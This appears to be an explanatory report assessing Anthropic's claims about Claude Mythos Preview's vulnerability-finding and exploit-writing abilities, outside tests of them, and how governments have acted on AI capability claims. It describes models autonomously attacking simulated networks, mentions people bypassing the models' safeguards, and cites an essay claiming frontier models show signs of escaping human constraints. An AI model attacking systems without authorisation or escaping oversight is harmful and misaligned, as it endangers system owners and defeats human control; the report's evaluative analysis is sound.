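On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most outsiders could not use the model, so they could not repeat Anthropic's tests or rule out that the warning was an advertisement. Since then a government institute, several security companies and the maintainers of widely used software have published their own results, which support some of Anthropic's claims better than others.

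### What Anthropic claimed in April

In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It shared the model with 11 large partners, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The company expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix critical software first.

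On the same day, Anthropic's own researchers described the evidence more cautiously. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they could not be certain the flaws were "definitely high- or critical-severity". Mythos Preview had rated the flaws itself, as low, medium, high or critical. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 of its reports, giving exactly the same rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. The figure of thousands was a projection from those reviews.

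The launch announcement presented that projection as a finding, so it was an overclaim when Anthropic made it, whatever the true number turned out to be. Anthropic as an organisation knew about the uncertainty, since its researchers had written it down. The two documents don't show whether the people who drafted the announcement thought the difference between a projection and a finding mattered.

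Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of flaws rested on just 198 manual reviews. How Anthropic chose the reports for review matters more than their number. If it had picked them at random, the true rate of agreement would probably be within about 4 percentage points of 89%, however many reports remained. But Anthropic sent the contractors the flaws that looked most severe first, so the rest might not hold up equally well.

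Tom's Hardware also overstated its case when it reported that Mythos Preview had been unable to exploit any of the flaws it found in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. Carlini and colleagues had said this only about flaws that an attacker might reach from another machine. They reported nearly a dozen working exploits for an attacker who already had an ordinary account on the machine.

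Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of its reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document does. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can check it against the hash from April. A match proves that Anthropic had the report by then, but not that the flaw is severe.

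### Danger as advertising

Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, accused Anthropic on a podcast of using fear to sell its model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, concluded after seeing one scan of his own code that the hype was mainly marketing. In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026), Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, said OpenAI and Anthropic were lying about danger to prop up their valuations before selling shares.

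Most of these critics had commercial interests of their own. Altman and Sharka both sell competing AI, and according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity model with restricted access within days of Anthropic's announcement. Schneier reportedly advises AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Stenberg had no rival product. Anthropic had the most to gain, because it planned to charge for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out, and it sold shares to the public seven months later.

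The critics also had a precedent in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked at OpenAI at the time.

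OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision. GPT-2 looks harmless today, so the episode was more a cautious forecast that did not come true than an exaggerated claim about capability. Nobody could test in advance OpenAI's fear about what people might do with the model's text, but maintainers could confirm or reject Anthropic's claims about flaws in their programs.

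Anthropic has rejected this kind of accusation before. In 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia accused it of using fear to present itself as the only responsible AI developer, which Amodei vehemently denied, according to Fortune (2025). VandeHei reports that Anthropic and OpenAI answered Sharka by pointing to private tests of models he has never seen. That may be true, but the public has to take the companies' word for it. Logan Graham, who leads the testing team at Anthropic, gave a different answer in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. He predicted that "within a year, Mythos will probably look quite dumb" beside newer models, and said the point was to prepare for those. That is an unusual way to market Mythos, though it also promotes Anthropic's later models.

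Withholding the model was weak evidence that it was powerful. A developer gives up less revenue by withholding a weak model than a strong one, so a developer with a weak model could easily do the same. Letting government testers and dozens of companies with expert security staff use the model was riskier, because they would have noticed if it was no better than its predecessor. A warning can also be both accurate and good publicity, as in Ding's model.

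### Controlled tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no AI products, tested Mythos Preview in two ways. The first was a set of puzzles in which a model has to break into a system to find hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

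The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to measure its reliability precisely, since a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce three successes. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

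The simulations were easier than most real targets. They had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI's testers also gave Mythos Preview network access and told it to attack. They concluded that, once it had access, it could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

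AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could account for much of the improvement. The Decoder reports that AISI also found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 well ahead of the trend in earlier models, so Anthropic was soon no longer the only company at the frontier.

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, had ten experts try Mythos Preview and called it "a major advance". The model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 looks larger as a ratio than as a success rate. XBOW's chart shows that Mythos Preview found about 11 vulnerabilities for every one it missed, compared with about 7.5 for GPT-5.5, which works out to success rates of roughly 92% and 88%.

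XBOW also found that Mythos Preview did only fairly well at judging which threats mattered and was mediocre at judging whether commands were safe to run. It was expensive too, and XBOW said giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. A buyer could reasonably choose GPT-5.5 even if Mythos Preview was more capable.

The gap was much wider when models had to write exploits. ExploitBench is a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview achieved full control, the most serious result, on 16 to 18 of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Anthropic had reported a similar jump in its own testing. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced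 181 working exploits.

Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench, as it acknowledged in its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). That is a reason to want another benchmark, but it does not by itself explain a gap this large. ExploitBench uses only known flaws, so it measures how well a model can exploit a flaw, not whether it can find one.

### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

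AISLE gave eight other models the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports that small, cheap models "recovered much of the same analysis". All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully identified the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such systems, and Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* advertises the company as matching Mythos at finding unknown flaws.

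AISLE had made the task much easier by isolating the faulty code and hinting at what to look for, whereas Anthropic's researchers had given Mythos Preview a whole project and little more instruction than to find a vulnerability. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to finding a needle in a single straw instead of a haystack. The commenter also noted that AISLE's models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 cases. A model that calls most code faulty will recognise real faults but will not save anyone much work. AISLE also did not test whether the other models could write working exploits.

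Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, ran a fairer comparison. It gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open models the files that contained the two flaws, along with ordinary programming tools, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw. Most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

AISLE answered part of the objection with a second experiment. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that runs a cheap model over every file in the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, without isolating any code in advance. The program found the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent researcher, clearbluejar, put the cost at under $100 and tried the same program with two even cheaper models. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw on the first run, though a repeat run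 cast doubt on that result.

These results are consistent if the FreeBSD flaw is the easier of the two and the software around a model matters as much as AISLE says. Semgrep's models might have done better in AISLE's program. But AISLE built its program after Anthropic had announced what there was to find, and a search is easier to design when you know it should succeed.

Fort also points to a tracker at the University of California, Berkeley, on which AISLE outranks Anthropic in four of eight categories, including the number of publicly catalogued flaws discovered. He concludes that Mythos is clearly not much better than other models at finding flaws. But the tracker compares the two organisations' published discoveries, and Anthropic had a large unpublished backlog. The counts also depend on how much time and money each company spent.

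### Firefox and curl

While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Anthropic says that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's engineers had to agree that each flaw was worth fixing, which makes their count harder to inflate than a model's own count. But Mozilla was not running a controlled experiment, and some of the increase may have come from extra effort or computing power.

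In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's code, and it reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others were false alarms, and the last was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

Defenders of Mythos Preview replied that curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and had few flaws left, but that is less convincing now. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and the rest low, after a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. One of them was 25 years old, and AISLE found several. A single pass with Mythos Preview had missed these flaws. But one scan by one person is a weak test of what a model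 can do, and the later searchers used several tools.

The evidence for a real advance is still good. AISI, which had no product to sell, and XBOW, which also works with competing models, both found Mythos Preview ahead of its predecessors. The evidence is strongest for exploits, where the differences were largest and AISLE offered no counter-example. It is weaker for finding flaws, because cheaper models in a well-designed system found some of the same ones. Schneier went too far when he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He complained in the same post that Anthropic was withholding its data, and one of his readers pointed out that he could not be so sure without it.

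### Counting the vulnerabilities

According to Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. Of those, they found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, including 1,094 (62.4%) that deserved a high or critical rating.

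Anthropic projected that 62.4% of all 6,202 would hold up, which comes to nearly 3,900. If the assessors had picked their 1,752 findings at random, the margin of error on that percentage would be

1.96 × √(0.624 × 0.376 / 1,752) = 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points, and the total would probably lie between 3,730 and 4,010. But Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious, so the other 4,450 may be weaker. If they held up only half as often, the total would be about 2,500. If none of them did, it would be 1,094.

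The headline count of "thousands" was therefore probably right, even for open-source software alone. Anthropic also reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own systems. That figure is much harder to judge, because Anthropic added up what the partners told it and has published few details. Cloudflare, which helps run many of the world's websites, accounted for 400 of the reported vulnerabilities.

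Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about how few of the flaws maintainers had fixed. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had already addressed this in its update, saying that most reports were recent, that a patch took two weeks on average, and that some overworked maintainers had asked it to slow down. Readers can check this explanation against later figures on Anthropic's public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the main totals from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

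| Findings of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. This is consistent with a slow process, but 12% is low, and most of the reports had reached maintainers without any outside check. By November the security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix. The November totals cover other Claude models too, so they cannot all be attributed to Mythos Preview.

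Anthropic also maintains a ledger that lists findings by their hashes and reveals details once the deadline for keeping them private has passed. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has examined it repeatedly. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, although Anthropic had referred to 88 published advisories. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202, while the dashboard gave 421. Delay may explain some of the gap, because the ledger holds back details that the dashboard's totals include, but Anthropic had given outsiders records that did not match.

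Some of Garrity's other criticisms are weaker. He doubted Anthropic's rate of real findings partly because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But a withdrawal is not necessarily a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, which produces a new hash. Garrity also calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the findings, but he counted every possible vulnerability, including thousands that no maintainer had heard about. The 202 fixed findings make up 9% of the 2,298 that the ledger listed as reported or fixed.

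Anthropic has also corrected its own count, disclosing that three of the dashboard's earlier totals were too high. Those totals fell between October and November, after the company discovered that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

### Rating the vulnerabilities

Mythos Preview has done worse at rating the severity of flaws than at finding them, though how inaccurate its ratings appear depends on which findings are examined and who rates them.

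| Date | Findings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | 198 reports that contractors reviewed | Exact agreement on 89% |
| May | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | Assessors confirmed 62.4% as high or critical |
| About September | Ledger entries with a maintainer's rating | Model rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |
| November | 1,430 ledger entries that Claude models rated high or critical | Security firms rated 96% high or critical |

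Selection probably explains most of the large apparent improvement from the May figure to the November one. The May figure includes false alarms and every real flaw that an assessor downgraded. The November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, so a flaw that a firm had downgraded to low would often not have reached the ledger.

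Even in this favourable group, the top rating was unreliable. Claude models rated 302 of the findings critical, and the firms agreed on 170 of them, or 56%. They lowered another 110 by one level, to high. The 88% exact agreement rate on Anthropic's dashboard obscures this because both sides rated most of the findings high.

Garrity's comparison with maintainers' ratings is the least flattering to the model and the most relevant to the people who have to fix the flaws, since maintainers know how others use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic says that maintainers apply rules specific to each project, which Claude cannot see when it rates a flaw. That is a fair explanation of the gap, but it also means that Claude's ratings leave out information that matters. Maintainers can misjudge flaws too, and some may prefer a low rating for a flaw in their own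 code. Their ratings exist mainly for flaws with a published advisory, which may not be typical of the rest.

The ratings were inflated by either standard, which makes it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first. A volunteer with time to fix three flaws this month has to choose among dozens of reports, most of them rated as urgent. Garrity complains that the ledger leaves out the scores for individual factors that normally go into a severity rating, such as how easily an attacker could reach the flaw. Publishing those scores would let maintainers see where their assessments differ from the model's.

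## What governments did with claims about AI

Software maintainers can check a report about their own code within days, but a government usually can't check a claim about a rival's AI that quickly. It may have to set a budget or write a rule before anyone knows whether the claim is true. A claim probably changed policy if officials soon did something they had not already planned and the people involved say the claim was the reason. Few cases meet both conditions, and the best documented is more than forty years old.

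### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American response

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) described the aim as a machine that could "think, talk and respond to voice commands". Its designers planned to express knowledge as logical rules and have many processors work out their consequences at the same time.

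The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to take the lead in AI. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee and suggested that DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded his work for years, could lead the response. Many computer scientists thought he was raising a false alarm, but Congress took the warning seriously.

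DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sought $50 million to start a programme called Strategic Computing. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), he and his computing chief, Robert Kahn, had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat to argue for the money. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later said, adding that he had done so "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. He also said that he had gone to Japan to gather material for the argument.

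Cooper did not create the alarm about Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to him that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan and urged the agency to spend substantially more than $50 million. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December. The executive summary of DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), justifies the programme by military need and recent technical advances, and does not mention Japan. It puts the cost of the first five years at about $600 million.

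The table compares the two programmes. The Japanese spending figure comes from Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), and the American one from Roland and Shiman.

| | Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A computer that thinks and converses | Machine intelligence for self-driving military vehicles, a pilot's assistant and battle management |
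| Spending | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | About $1 billion |
| Main shortfall | No conversing machine, and little industry demand for the technology | No general machine intelligence |
| Useful results | Advances in parallel computing and logic programming, and many trained engineers | Faster parallel computers, better speech recognition and military planning software |

By 1989 the Japanese team had built a machine with 64 processors, rather than the 1,000 it had originally announced. The machine could not talk, but how well its hardware and programming language worked together impressed American experts who saw a smaller version. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had believed in the approach, judged that the project had met its technical goals and shown that the approach was practical, but had not shown that it was better than the alternatives. The computer industry had meanwhile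 moved in another direction. In 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone who wanted it, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced by Watkins in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

Strategic Computing also fell short. Two eminent engineers, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted from early on that AI was ready for the uses DARPA had promised. Brooks wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". But their dissent appeared in a December 1984 report, a year after Congress had approved the money. The programme did produce software that the military used in 1990 to plan how to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

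The claim that Japan was about to overtake the United States was wrong. Feigenbaum seems to have believed it. Cooper said years later that he had not, though he may have been exaggerating his cunning. Roland and Shiman conclude that the claim did more than any other argument to win over Congress. Congress might still have paid for a smaller programme without it, because Reagan was expanding the defence budget and DARPA had a good reputation. Even with these doubts, the evidence is more direct than in any later AI case, since an official admitted using a threat he did not believe in and a congressional aide is on record asking for more money because of it.

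### Claims of a Chinese AGI project

More recent claims have been about China and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks. According to a *New Yorker* report described in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said that OpenAI would need billions in government money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026).

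China did publish a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. But its target was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, which suggests industrial policy rather than a crash programme to build AGI. Altman may have misread the plan or believed a rumour, and it is unclear from published accounts whether he knew the claim was false. He made it to some of the few people who could check it, and it does not seem to have won OpenAI government funding, since the company went on to raise its billions from Microsoft and other private investors.

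The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress, had more influence. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. In the commission's 2021 final report, Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The commission said China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). That forecast was conditional, and the decade runs until 2031. Calling China a peer was a claim about existing capability, but "many areas" is too vague to test.

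The commission asked the government to spend $40 billion on AI research, increase the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tighten controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Transformer reports that Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission, was one of several officials behind those controls. The commission could have influenced the decision through him, but he and his colleagues might have favoured controls anyway. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, less than half of what a fivefold increase would have required.

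Schmidt and Work also suggested spending about $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing. Their main reason was that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the world's most advanced chips. Anyone could check the plant's location, and the argument had little to do with how good China's AI was. Congress had authorised a programme of support for chipmakers in January 2021, two months before the final report, so the report cannot have started it.

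In November 2024 another advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, went further. Its top recommendation to Congress, as quoted by MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of Helberg's claim and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending that the United States build it. He also found basic errors, such as references to a non-existent product called "ChatGPT-3". Seth, a reader who replied to him, argued that such mistakes mattered little if AGI was near, and that China's public statements were a poor guide to its private plans. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence counted against the claim. This is unpersuasive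 because a report that barely discusses AGI gives little sign that the commission searched hard. Helberg's claim was therefore unsupported, but not shown to be false.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) also argues that whichever country first secures a lead in certain key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour. A reader who accepts this would want the United States to build AGI first even if China were not trying. Congress did not act quickly on this argument or the one about China's plans. In February 2025, two commissioners were still making the case for the programme (Axios, 2025).

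### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Journalists soon reported that DeepSeek had built it for less than $6 million, while American companies were spending billions. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value.

The cost figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model on which it had built R1. The company multiplied the chip time it had used by an assumed rental price:

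2.788 million hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million.

DeepSeek stated that its cost figure covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek's claim was therefore much narrower than the one in the headlines. People who compared the figure with American companies' spending on data centres were comparing the cost of renting chips to train one model with the cost of building facilities to train and run many models.

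President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, as his party had promised in its platform the previous July. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, later cited R1 in defense of that decision, saying it showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to cancel the order.

Sacks was right that the race was competitive. Outsiders could download R1 and test its abilities themselves instead of taking DeepSeek's word for them. But the low cost figure did not settle what the United States should do about chips. An official could conclude that export controls were pointless because DeepSeek had managed with limited hardware, or that they should be tightened because such an efficient company would be even more formidable with better chips.

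### How companies use the race with China

Companies have invoked China to support very different policies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan. According to Transformer, the company invoked China in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

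A government may make the decision a company wanted for reasons other than the company's argument. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website carrying the warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings. He may also have had unstated reasons, but his veto message is not evidence that the warning about China persuaded him.

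Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nvidia both want America to win the AI race with China, but they disagree about restricting chip exports. Amodei wants tighter controls and argues that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Belief in a race therefore cannot by itself explain why the Biden administration restricted exports while several of Trump's advisers favoured selling more.

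The advisers' views on AGI explain more. If AGI is near and will give its first owner lasting dominance, denying China chips makes sense. If it is far off, the better goal may be to get as much of the world as possible using American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks, who also favored exports, had invested in several technology companies, but so had many people on the other side.

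### Evidence that the race is real

Transformer concludes that Silicon Valley has overstated the AGI race with China. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The country's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing also had not made a concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a state AGI programme on the American model would probably require.

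This is good evidence against an open, state-run crash programme before the spring of 2026. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, several of whose leaders have said they want to build AGI. Transformer notes that Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But DeepSeek had already shown that a company with fewer resources could build a competitive model. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, so the claim that China is a serious competitor is much better supported than the claim that it had an AGI Manhattan Project.

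Chinese officials have also begun to write more strongly about the risks of AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party thought about AI "in a very instrumental way", as a means to economic, political and social goals. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

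The essay is hard to reconcile with the view that China's leadership sees AI only as a tool for industry. It does not show that China is racing to build AGI, because a government that fears losing control of AI might instead slow down or seek an agreement with its rival.

American claims may have influenced China's thinking. Seth argued in November 2024 that China was probably still deciding whether to race, and that American hostility would push it towards doing so. The only direct evidence in Transformer's article is an anecdote. A participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, which opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. If American talk of a race helped start one, later evidence of Chinese racing would not prove the original claims correct.

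### Warnings about dangerous models

Governments have also acted on claims about the danger of American models. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, officials warned banks about the risk of cyberattacks. Such a warning needs less proof than a new weapons programme, because banks benefit from faster security repairs even if the threat is smaller than they feared. Outside tests later confirmed that the model was a real advance, especially at writing exploits.

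On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop anyone who was not a US national, including foreigners living in the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) names a 2018 export-control law as the most likely basis. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but had never sent one this broad about an AI model.

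The reported reason was that people had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and also found in other companies' models. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Amazon had raised the concerns, and the administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm, though it also develops its own models.

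In a letter on 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place. He let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Axios reported after this letter that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the concerns. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

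Officials presumably took the abilities of Anthropic's models seriously when they issued the order, because getting around a model's safeguards is dangerous only if the model can do serious harm without them. The order is therefore not evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated those abilities. But officials published no tests, so the order does not independently confirm Anthropic's claims either.

It is easier to show that the concerns about safeguards changed policy. Until then the administration had opposed restrictions on American AI models, and an executive order earlier that month had praised "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers. The government may also have had other motives. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. Without the text of the order, outsiders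 cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

### Acting on false claims and dismissing true ones

A government can waste money or provoke a rival by acting on an inflated claim, and it can leave itself exposed by dismissing a true one. How sure it needs to be before acting depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a response costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if the claim is true. The government should respond if it thinks the claim is more than 10% likely to be true, because the expected savings then exceed the cost.

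Now suppose that responding to a false claim would also push the rival into a race it had not planned, at a further cost of 30. Acting on a false claim then costs 40, and the break-even probability *p* is where

90*p* = 40(1 − *p*), so *p* = 40/130, or about 31%.

A response that might provoke a rival therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that would not. Strategic Computing was a fairly safe response to a false alarm, because it produced useful technology and did not set off a military race with Japan. A public American project to beat China to AGI could do more damage if the claim behind it were false. The June order did not commit the United States to a long programme, and the government reversed it within three weeks, but customers abroad lost access to tools they were using to defend their networks.

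The historical record probably makes overreaction look more common than it is. A programme that responds to a false alarm leaves historians budgets, contracts and the accounts of disappointed engineers. When officials dismiss a true claim, there may be no decision to record, and the harm may not appear for years. American intelligence agencies made both mistakes about Soviet missiles, predicting far too many in the 1950s and too few in the 1960s.

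Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI, made before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, may prove to be a mistake of the second kind. That result makes "effectively proven wrong" much harder to defend, though it does not show that AGI has arrived. If powerful AI is close, selling more chips to China carries a risk that the policy's supporters gave too little weight.

A government can sometimes test a claim before deciding whether to act on it. In the second example above, suppose officials think the claim is 20% likely to be true. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 40, or −14, so ignoring the claim would be better. But if a reliable test reduces the payoff by 2, testing first and responding only if the claim is true has an expected value of 0.2 × 90 − 2, or 16. The test is worthwhile even though the claim is probably false, provided the result arrives in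 time to act on it.

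## Outside testing and audits of AI developers

A government that wants a capability claim tested before acting on it usually needs someone outside the developer to run the test. Several public and private bodies now run such tests. They rarely have a legal right to see anything, so most of what they can establish depends on what developers agree to show them.

### How an outside evaluation works

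Suppose a developer announces that its coding agent fixes 90% of software bugs without human help. The evaluator first has to turn this into a claim that a test could disprove, which means agreeing with the developer on which bugs and what kind of program it covers, and who decides whether a bug is fixed. They might settle on bugs that take a professional one to four hours to fix, with hidden checks to decide success. The agreed claim is often narrower than the original, so the evaluator should publish both versions together.

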